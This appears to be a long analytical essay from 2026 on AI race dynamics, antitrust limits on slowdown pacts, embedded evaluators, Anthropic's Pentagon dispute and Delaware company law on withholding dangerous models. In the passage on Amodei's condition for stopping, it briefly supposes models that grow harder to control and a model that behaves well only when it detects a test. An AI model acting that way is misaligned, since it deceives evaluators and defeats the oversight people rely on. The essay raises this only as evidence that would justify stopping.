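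When fear is strong, a company prefers to hold back if its rival holds back (5 against 3) and to go ahead if its rival goes ahead (−2 against −5). Game theorists call this an assurance game. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 5p − 5(1 − p) for holding back and 3p − 2(1 − p) for going ahead, so the company should hold back when p is above 60%.

Verification can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose evaluators reveal a broken promise a quarter of the way through the period, and the other company then goes ahead too. The company that cheated gets the 6-point outcome for a quarter of the time and the 1-point outcome for the rest, or 2.25 in all, which is less than the 5 it would have earned by keeping its word. Holding back is then worthwhile if a company is at least about 21% confident that its rival will too.

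This works only if the company that kept its word can catch up. Where AI is helping to build better AI, a secret lead of a few months might be decisive, so evaluators would have to notice a breach much sooner than that. They would also have to be inside both companies. When Anthropic alone admits evaluators, it gives its rivals a reason to trust it but learns nothing about what they are doing.

The table is more seriously limited as a guide to duty because it counts only harm to the companies themselves. Following a rival that has already gone ahead is worth 4 points of market share. If the follower's model would add more than 4 points of harm in total, including harm to strangers, a company that gave strangers' losses full weight would hold back even if its rival did not. The prisoner's dilemma explains why a self-interested company goes ahead, but it does not show that going ahead is permissible.

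### More rivals and better-informed rivals

Real races have more than two contestants. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

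If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the cut also makes the team more likely to cause a disaster if it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at a safety level of s = µ/(en), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ is at least en.

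The paper has similar formulas for better-informed teams. With µ = 2, so that capability can vary twice as much as safety, and e = 1, so that a rival's victory seems as bad as a disaster, they give these results:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

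More rivals make this race more dangerous, with one exception in the model. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Less enmity also lowers the risk. Halving e cuts the 60% in the table to 20%.

More surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know where they stand. A leader that knows the runner-up is close cuts its precautions just enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting its own to overtake. A team that knows nothing about its position must choose one safety level for every case, and it chooses a more careful one.

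Real companies can hardly avoid learning about each other's progress, because they can try out each other's products. They also compete repeatedly, whereas the model has a single race with a single prize. The model's result on information still matters to Amodei's plan, because evaluators have to show rivals that a company is keeping its word without revealing how close those rivals are to catching up. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust, and therefore an agreement, harder to achieve.

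### The antitrust obstacle

If the imagined board phoned its rival and proposed that both wait six weeks, the call itself could get them sued. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay competing products looks very much like one. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would endanger the public.

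Amodei therefore asked Washington for a narrow waiver to let rival companies hold certain conversations about safety. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and are seeking damages of three times their losses.

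*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They argue that Amodei's essay was the offer, that Altman's reply was the acceptance, and that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew the risk. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Several executives can favour a slower pace without having agreed to anything, but the plaintiffs also cite a statement by OpenAI's policy chief that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

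Shared restraint is no easier to arrange legally in Europe. Constantin notes that the European Union abolished individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004, and that its only lenient guidance since then on standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

Critics doubt that companies should get a waiver at all. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would set the limits for everybody. Both complaints apply more strongly to an agreement on speed than to a shared method for testing viruses or computer attacks. This is a problem for Amodei's plan, because an agreement on speed would make the most difference.

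Antitrust law is only a limited excuse for a company's lack of restraint. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements, so a company may still delay its own model for its own reasons, publish its testing methods and lobby for a law that binds everyone. If Congress limited how fast companies could develop AI, they would be obeying a statute and would not need to bargain with each other.

### A condition that may never be met

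A company that will hold back only if its rivals do can keep building as long as one rival refuses. Governments can use the same excuse. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause", because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A company can then wait for its rivals, while they wait for the US government and it waits for China's, even though each of them may be sincere.

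Sincerity is easier to judge if the company says in advance what would satisfy it. It could name the rivals that must agree, how long it would wait and what proof it would trust. A standing offer such as "we will wait three months if these two companies do" would let outsiders see who was refusing. The lawsuit shows, however, why a company's lawyers might advise against publishing one. Amodei has campaigned for the condition to be met and opened his company to inspection, which is more than someone merely looking for an excuse would do. But he leaves the terms of an agreement vague, and Anthropic has already dropped its earlier promise to pause on its own.

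He does state one condition for stopping that doesn't depend on rivals. In the November essay he writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". It is hard to say what evidence would change that belief. When an agent misbehaves, its developers can always conclude that they built this one badly and will do better next time. Stronger evidence might be a series of models that grew harder to control as they grew more capable, despite the best available methods, or a model that behaved well only when it detected a test. He names no such result, and he leaves the judgment to the people who would lose most by stopping.

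Embedded evaluators could make that judgment less private. By October 2026 six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture, a consulting firm, will also supply evaluators, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they report it, and no settled way to pay for their work.

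The first results show both the value of the arrangement and its limits. Without evaluators, the public would have had only Anthropic's version. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, with a higher figure considered plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

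The public still can't check the evaluators' reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The race model partly supports that worry, but the redactions also make it harder for rivals to confirm that Anthropic is keeping its word. METR also can't order Anthropic to stop. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Karpf objects that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent are effective only because government penalties back them up.

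### Doubts from outside the industry

Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown was possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world, because it would need so much cooperation between companies and governments. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, said that until companies make firm, public commitments, their outside auditors are "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

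Amodei can reply to Wachter that his plan does not need the whole world to agree at once. A few American companies could begin, and governments could agree on the easiest bans before attempting a speed limit. By November the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline is far short of a limit on what either country may build. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that countries have made efforts on this scale before. Its author is still fairly pessimistic, even about regulation within one country.

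Tabassi's objection is easier to answer, since companies could publish the terms on which evaluators work and give up the power to change them. Wachter suggests that governments do more to hold AI companies responsible for the risks they create, and limit their access to the electricity and water that data centres need, neither of which requires rivals to trust each other.

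## The case that the decision does not belong to companies

The decision stays with the company whether the imagined board holds back alone or waits for its rivals to join. Some critics object because they think managers work for investors and should leave public goals to government. Others think private executives have no standing to decide what risks a society runs.

### Friedman's argument for investors

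The economist Milton Friedman made the investor-first case in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, a 1970 essay for the New York Times Magazine. An executive, he wrote, is an employee of the shareholders, who usually want as much money as the company can make within the law and "ethical custom". In his view, an executive who cuts pollution more than the law requires, and more than is good for the business, is spending the shareholders' money on a cause of his own. Friedman compared this to levying a tax and deciding how to spend it. He thought those were jobs for government, under the control of elections and courts, and doubted that businesspeople knew how to do them well.

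Suppose the six-week delay would cost the imagined company $500 million in sales. Friedman would ask who authorized the directors to spend that much of other people's money on public safety. He would not object if they delayed to protect the company itself from ruin, and the business judgment rule gives a board wide freedom to decide when a delay is needed for that purpose.

Friedman's essay also made exceptions that matter for AI companies. Owners who run their own business may give up profit for a cause, because the money is theirs. People may also found a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as a hospital, and its managers should then pursue that purpose. A public benefit corporation lies between a hospital and an ordinary business. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that Anthropic's status as one could cause some investors to discount its stock. If they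 do pay less for that reason, they have little basis in Friedman's argument to object when the directors follow the stated purpose.

More recent defenders of investor-first management put more weight on accountability. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), argue that directors who are allowed to weigh everyone's interests are harder for anyone to hold to account, and that they have little incentive to give up profit for outsiders anyway. They also worry that promises of good corporate behaviour weaken the demand for laws that would protect people. If they are right, a safety framework could do harm even when the company intends to follow it, by persuading legislators that they don't need to act.

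The investor-first argument depends on government doing its part, and on money being able to repair the harm a company does. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales tested the second condition in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). Shareholders can give to charity as easily as their company can, so the company may as well pay them the money. But if a shop sells high-capacity gun magazines, its shareholders cannot cheaply undo the harm with their dividends, and it would be better not to sell the magazines. An AI model that helps people make viruses is a similar case, because investors could not use the profits to reverse an epidemic.

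### The democratic objection

Karpf objects to the power of the executives, whichever company they work for. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier? Not Dario Amodei* (2026), he grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes his own warnings. But he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company can revise them when they get in its way, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay its share sale. Karpf thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well.

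Karpf applies this to the evaluators who work inside Anthropic. The company advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that evaluators who do similar work for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and that if the industry's own funders match the salaries, the evaluators will depend on those funders. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud the auditor failed to stop.

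The democratic objection counts more heavily against releasing a system than against holding it back, so it gives the imagined board no reason to launch on Monday. A company that launches is also deciding, on everyone's behalf, that the risk is acceptable. If executives have no standing to make that judgment, they have no standing to impose the risk, and waiting at least leaves a legislature time to decide.

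OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, argues that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". In the same week, Anthropic proposed that the leading companies find a coordinated way to pause. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* presented the two statements as rival approaches.

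Yet OpenAI's plan would leave the decision with the imagined board. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but it could not block a launch. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and say how it had responded to them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could launch without penalty. OpenAI says the centre should be able to take on new responsibilities later, and elsewhere it supports an international organization that could slow frontier development "when needed". Until governments create such powers, companies' separate decisions would still determine the pace of AI under this plan.

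### What people lose when a company withholds a model

Holding back also imposes losses on people who had no say in the decision. A model might help find a drug, catch a software flaw before criminals do or teach a child whose school has no mathematics teacher. People who miss these benefits usually never find out, and they cannot sue for a treatment that nobody developed. If a company weighs their losses in private, it is accountable to nobody for the result.

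Critics of drug regulation have long made a similar complaint, that officials have reason to be too cautious because the victims of a harmful drug are visible, while patients who die waiting for a good one are not. An AI company has more reason to hurry, because it earns money only if customers can use its models, but that doesn't mean it counts the benefits correctly. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created. A company also undercounts the harm, since it can lose no more than it owns.

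If a release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would destroy the company's entire $1 trillion value, the company's own expected loss is $10 billion, however large the disaster.

| Invented case | Benefit to everyone | Company's share of the benefit | Expected harm to everyone | Better for society | Better for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A profitable model and a $50 trillion disaster | $300 billion | $20 billion | $500 billion | Hold back | Release |
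| A less profitable model and a $10 trillion disaster | $300 billion | $5 billion | $100 billion | Release | Hold back |

A company that follows its self-interest makes the wrong decision in both rows. This is a good reason for someone else to weigh the benefits against the risks, but it doesn't justify launching before anyone has done so.

Leaving the decision to a government would not give everyone a say either. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, recalls that in June the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend two models and that developers in India lost access to them overnight. Those developers could not vote in American elections or for Anthropic's directors.

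### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

In the sharpest clash between a company and a state, Anthropic refused a demand over the uses of a model it had already built and supplied, not a demand to build one. According to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Its contracts ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

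Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the court's opinion to reconstruct the events. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), told his staff to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term, and it refused on the 26th.

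Anthropic gave different grounds for the two exclusions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports its position that AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The objection to weapons is close to a duty to refrain, since it would no longer apply once the systems were safe enough, and Amodei allowed that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. The objection to surveillance would hold even if the model worked perfectly. DW quotes Amodei conceding that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but saying that in a narrow set of cases AI could undermine democratic values.

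On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label no American company had received before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The designation shut Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work on them. Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars. OpenAI made its own deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the government's first moves against Anthropic.

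Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so two courts heard the case. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She wrote that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" in criticizing it (quoted in Associated Press, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*, 2026). Her order allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026), but not to punish the company for refusing its terms and saying why.

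The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It ruled by two votes to one under a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. It held that the law requires no bad motive. It also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

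Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deceptive acts, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association, likewise objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a defence against foreign spying into a means of coercing suppliers.

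On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing may come too late for Anthropic to win back the Pentagon's classified work. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of it had already moved off Anthropic's models.

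Neither court ordered Anthropic to supply anything, so a company may still refuse, though refusing has consequences. But on the majority's reading, almost any safeguard that a company builds into a model could count as denying the customer a function. Constantin also reports a presidential memo from June that bars suppliers from disabling or modifying, without government approval, a model that troops depend on. A company that finds a danger after supplying the military may therefore be unable to withdraw the model on its own, which makes its decision about whether to sign much more important.

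The dispute is awkward for anyone who thinks elected governments should decide, because a private company refused an elected government's demand. But the demand came from a department's contracting policy, not from a law in which Congress had decided when machines may kill, and a judge found that officials had punished a critic. Democratic control of AI also requires that people be able to refuse the government and argue with it in public.

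An article in Small Wars Journal criticizes Anthropic's virtue as "selective", since Amodei predicts that AI will drive unemployment to 20% while his company sells AI as fast as it can. This inconsistency supports the democratic objection, though it doesn't make the refusal wrong. Such inconsistency suggests that limits chosen by one company will reflect which harms its leaders happen to care about most.

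### Duties while there is no adequate law

Amodei agrees that lawmakers should set the limits. In an interview on 28 February (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026), he argued that Congress needed to establish guardrails because the technology was outpacing the law. People who think companies have a duty to hold back can accept this and add that the duty applies until lawmakers act. A factory owner who learns that the factory's waste is killing people should stop dumping it without waiting for a new law.

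Friedman anticipated the argument that some problems are too urgent to wait for the political process, and he rejected it. He thought that people who made it had failed to persuade their fellow citizens and were trying to get by undemocratic means what they could not get by democratic ones. His objection has some force when a legislature has considered a limit and voted it down, but much less when a company found the danger last week in its own tests and legislators have not seen the results. A short delay also leaves legislators free to decide later.

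A company cannot credibly say it is waiting for a law while it works to weaken that law. OpenAI's blueprint asks Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) notes that the blueprint appeared alongside a bipartisan draft bill, in the week that Altman met congressional leaders. OpenAI has since asked Congress to pass mandatory national regulation before it adjourns. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, and Karpf says that Amodei has only called for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage over its rivals. Lobbying is not in itself a sign of bad faith, because companies know things that legislators need to hear. A better test is whether a company supports a law that could stop its own next release. OpenAI's blueprint fails that test because it denies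 the federal evaluator the power to block a release.

The critics differ on what would show that a company's restraint is legitimate. Friedman's exceptions suggest that an investor-first critic would accept a legal requirement, a credible case that the delay protects the company's long-term value, or a purpose that investors had agreed to when they bought their shares. A shareholder vote to wait would also satisfy that critic, but not Karpf, who would want rules written outside the industry and backed by government penalties. Someone worried about lost benefits would want the company to publish its reasons for a delay and an end date, and to let an outside body overrule delays as well as launches.

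A statute could satisfy all of them. Without one, the imagined board could still publish its test results, say what finding would end the delay and invite the government to take over the decision. These steps would make the delay easier to challenge and reverse, though they would not give the directors a mandate.

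## Whether company law lets directors put safety before profit

The imagined board would lose little by publishing its test results. It faces a harder decision if the six weeks pass, the virus result holds up and nobody can remove the dangerous ability without ruining the model. The directors must then vote on whether to withhold a product that they expect to earn $2 billion (an invented figure) and that no law forbids them to sell. Whether they may give up that much of their shareholders' money depends partly on what kind of company they run. Most of the relevant law comes from Delaware, the legal home of OpenAI, Anthropic and most large American companies.

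### The vote at an ordinary corporation

On the usual reading of Delaware law, directors of an ordinary corporation may look after employees, customers or the public only as a way of benefiting shareholders in the long run. If directors gave away $2 billion for any other purpose, a shareholder could sue them.

A shareholder who sued directors for putting safety before profit would probably lose, because the business judgment rule requires the shareholder to prove a conflict of interest, a failure to become informed or bad faith. According to Gad Weiss's 2026 law-review article *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, bad faith means that the directors intended harm or deliberately neglected their duties. A shareholder can also argue that a decision wasted the company's money, but the decision must have been utterly irrational, not just unwise.

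The directors also have a good financial reason to withhold the model. If it helped cause an epidemic, the company would face lawsuits, lose customers and perhaps have to close. For a company worth $1 trillion, the $2 billion is 0.2% of its value, so withholding the model makes shareholders better off on average if releasing it has more than a 0.2% chance of destroying the company. For a company worth $20 billion, the chance would have to exceed 10%. Nobody can measure such chances precisely, but the business judgment rule doesn't require directors to be right about them.

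Directors face more legal risk if they admit to putting something else ahead of shareholders. The classic case is Dodge v. Ford (1919). Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends although his company had a huge surplus. He wanted to cut the price of his cars and build a large new plant, and he said he wanted to spread the benefits of industry to as many people as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. Michigan's supreme court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its shareholders' profit, and it ordered a special dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop the new plant, because judges are not business experts. Withholding a model is a decision about what to sell, so it is more like Ford's decision to build the plant than his refusal to pay the dividend.

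Delaware's best-known case on the point is eBay v. Newmark, from 2010. eBay had bought 28.4% of the classified-advertising site craigslist in 2004, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, who controlled the rest, had little interest in making more money from the site. When eBay started a competing site, they responded with several measures, including a rights plan, or "poison pill", that would have diluted eBay's stake if it bought more shares. They argued that they were protecting craigslist's culture. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, cancelled the plan. The judge wrote that directors cannot use such a plan to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization", as quoted in Skadden's *The eBay Decision* (2010).

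*AI Governance*, by the investment firm Variant, explains why public benefit corporations exist by reading *eBay v. Newmark* to mean that directors of an ordinary corporation may not put a mission ahead of shareholders' returns. The court's decision was narrower. Judges are more suspicious of defences against another shareholder than of ordinary business decisions, because directors may be protecting their own power. The opinion applies a stricter test to craigslist's rights plan than to a change in how the company elected its board, which the judge allowed. A note in Open Casebook adds that eBay never sued to make craigslist pursue profit.

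A careful lawyer would still want the board's minutes to record that releasing the model could ruin the company. If the directors recorded only a duty to humanity as their reason for withholding it, and conceded that shareholders would be poorer, they would invite a lawsuit. Weiss cites scholars who think courts cannot in practice enforce the duty to maximize shareholders' wealth unless directors openly admit to ignoring it. But the directors must believe the reason they give, because misleading investors about how the company weighs safety against returns can be securities fraud.

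Weiss adds that venture capitalists almost never sue founders, because they would struggle to find new deals afterwards. This protection weakens once a company sells shares to the public, since pension funds and day traders don't need a good reputation with founders. The long-term argument also fails if the directors have agreed to sell the whole company for cash, because its shareholders then have no long-term interest in it and the directors must generally get them the best price. A board that withheld its most valuable model during such a sale would be much easier to sue.

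### When a founder has most of the votes

Outside shareholders at Google and Meta can sue too, but they cannot replace the directors. According to Variant, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 13% of Meta's shares but a majority of its votes. In 2024 most of the other shareholders backed a proposal to give the lead independent director power over the board's agenda, but Zuckerberg's votes alone defeated it.

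A director who holds a majority of the votes still owes duties to the other shareholders. Newmark and Buckmaster held a majority and still lost in court. If Zuckerberg had Meta withhold the $2 billion model, he would bear about $260 million of the loss and the other shareholders would bear the remaining $1.74 billion. Friedman's exception for owners who give up their own money would cover only Zuckerberg's part.

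In practice, though, a founder can more easily withhold or release a system than a chief executive whom investors could dismiss. The founder can also get rid of internal bodies that might object to a release. Google promised the founders of DeepMind, the AI laboratory it bought, an independent ethics board. According to Variant, that board met once before Google replaced it.

### The duty to monitor

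The business judgment rule lets the directors withhold the model but does not require them to. The duty to monitor is the closest company law comes to requiring it. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a health-care company whose employees had allegedly broken federal law on payments for patient referrals. Directors breach it if they make no attempt to set up a system for learning about serious problems, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Either failure counts as disloyalty, and a Delaware company may excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

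The leading modern case is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine 2019), a shareholder's suit against the directors of Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream manufacturer. Blue Bell had five positive tests for the bacterium listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew, but the board's minutes show no discussion of listeria until the company had begun to recall products in February 2015. Three people died in the outbreak. Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, let the suit go ahead. He pointed out that Blue Bell made a single product and could thrive only if customers trusted it to be safe. Yet on the facts alleged, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems.

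Boeing's shareholders brought a similar case after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), they alleged that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warnings between the two crashes. The judge let most of the case proceed, and JD Supra reported that the defendants settled for $237.5 million. Because the shareholders had sued on Boeing's behalf, the settlement compensated the company, not the passengers' families.

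*Boeing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) places the ruling in a series of recent cases in which directors faced possible personal liability after product-safety disasters. Such claims are still very hard to win, and courts call Caremark "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff (Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019).

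Safety testing is arguably as central to a frontier AI company as clean machinery is to an ice-cream maker, so the imagined directors would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's board if the virus result had never reached them because nobody had to report it. But they do have the result, and the duty to monitor concerns what directors find out and whether they pay attention. A board can therefore study the evidence, hear the safety team's objections and still release the model without breaching that duty.

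The duty is also weaker when the dangerous conduct is legal. Blue Bell and Boeing were both subject to detailed safety regulations. Strine's wording covers a company's "operational viability" as well as its legal compliance, but judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to monitor a purely commercial risk. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to break into its customers' networks. Security was critical to SolarWinds, but the shareholders could not show that the directors had let the company break the law or had otherwise acted in bad faith. If no statute forbids selling the imagined model, a suit over its release would face the same difficulty.

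New AI statutes could narrow this gap. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that ignores its own framework may be breaking the law. Under Delaware law, directors who knowingly decide to break the law act in bad faith, even if the decision is profitable. Applying that rule to safety frameworks would naturally extend the older cases, but a company writes its own framework and might set limits so loose that its model does not cross them.

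### What the PBC statute requires

A PBC is subject to the rest of Delaware's corporation law, including the duty to monitor, except where the PBC statute sets different rules. The statute's main provisions are in three sections of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*.

Under section 362, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. A public benefit is a positive effect on people or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. The definition includes reducing negative effects, so keeping a dangerous model off the market can qualify. The same section requires the PBC to balance that benefit against profit and the interests of the people it affects.

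Section 365 makes directors responsible for the balance but exposes them to little risk of liability if they get it wrong. They owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. The directors must weigh the interests of someone who might die in an epidemic, but that person has no claim against them under the statute if they don't. Towards shareholders, they satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

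The same section lets a company excuse directors from paying damages for striking the wrong balance, provided they had no conflict of interest. Owning the company's shares is not in itself a conflict, so a director with a large shareholding can vote to release the model and still be protected.

In the $2 billion vote, the main advantage of a public benefit corporation (PBC) is that directors who withhold the model can truthfully record that they are giving up shareholders' money to protect strangers. But the directors could also study the virus result and release the model because it would help patients, or because a rival already sells something similar. A court would probably accept that decision too, since a sensible person might agree with it.

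Under Section 367, only shareholders can challenge either vote by suing to enforce the balance, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported that OpenAI's valuation was approaching $1 trillion. At a private company worth that much, shareholders would need $20 billion worth of shares to sue, which only a few very large investors could hold. After a listing, they would need only $2 million worth.

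A safety charity could then gain the right to sue by investing $2 million, though for a derivative suit it would need to have owned shares when the board made the decision. But an investor who wanted the model released could sue just as easily, because shareholders' returns are among the interests the board must balance.

The statute specifies no remedy. Variant writes that a successful plaintiff can get only an order to change course, not money. The statute contains no such limit, but plaintiffs would often get no money anyway, because a company can excuse its directors from damages. A public benefit corporation (PBC) must also report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report or have an outsider check it, as Marquis (2025) complains in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*.

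### The enforcement record

No court appears to have enforced a company's public purpose under such a statute. Variant found no example in the United States since Maryland passed the first such statute in 2010, and Weiss found no report of anyone in Delaware suing to enforce the balancing requirement. Four listed Delaware PBCs have faced shareholder suits, but over other matters. The lack of cases might mean that directors have behaved well, but it could as easily be because even a successful suit would probably bring the shareholder no money.

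Variant treats Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI as the only attempt to enforce a mission. The suit was a poor test of the public benefit corporation (PBC) statute, because Musk sued over promises from OpenAI's time as a nonprofit, and its business became a PBC only in October 2025. A jury found in May 2026 that he had waited too long to sue, so the court never ruled on whether the mission was binding.

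A PBC whose directors find the purpose inconvenient can also ask its shareholders to drop it. Delaware once required a two-thirds vote to drop the status and let dissenting shareholders have a court set a fair price for their shares. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still lists a section on special votes and appraisal rights, but the legislature has since removed those protections. A simple majority is now enough unless the company's certificate requires more.

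Variant cites a 2024 study by the law professor Jens Dammann, who found that only four of the nineteen public benefit corporations on American stock markets required more than a simple majority vote to weaken their mission. Even a stricter voting requirement can fail if its wording leaves gaps. The Trade Desk, an advertising company, had a two-thirds rule, but in 2024 a Delaware judge let it move its legal home to Nevada on a simple majority because the rule did not mention such a move.

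xAI, which gave up its status in May 2024, had held it under Nevada's version of the law. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, its stated purpose was to do society and the environment real good overall, and Nevada required it to publish a yearly report on its progress. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relays a CNBC investigation which found that xAI never filed one. A month after the change, xAI began running dozens of gas turbines at its Memphis data centre without the pollution controls it had promised. The timing is suggestive, but nothing in the record suggests that the old status would have stopped the turbines. So few people noticed the change that Marquis, a management professor who was criticizing AI companies' use of the form, still called xAI a PBC in July 2025.

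### What the law permits and what it requires

Company law nearly always permits the directors to withhold the model, but it rarely requires them to.

| What the directors do | Ordinary corporation | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model because a disaster could ruin the company | Lawful | Lawful |
| Withhold it and admit that shareholders will be worse off | Open to challenge | Lawful if they are informed and have no conflict |
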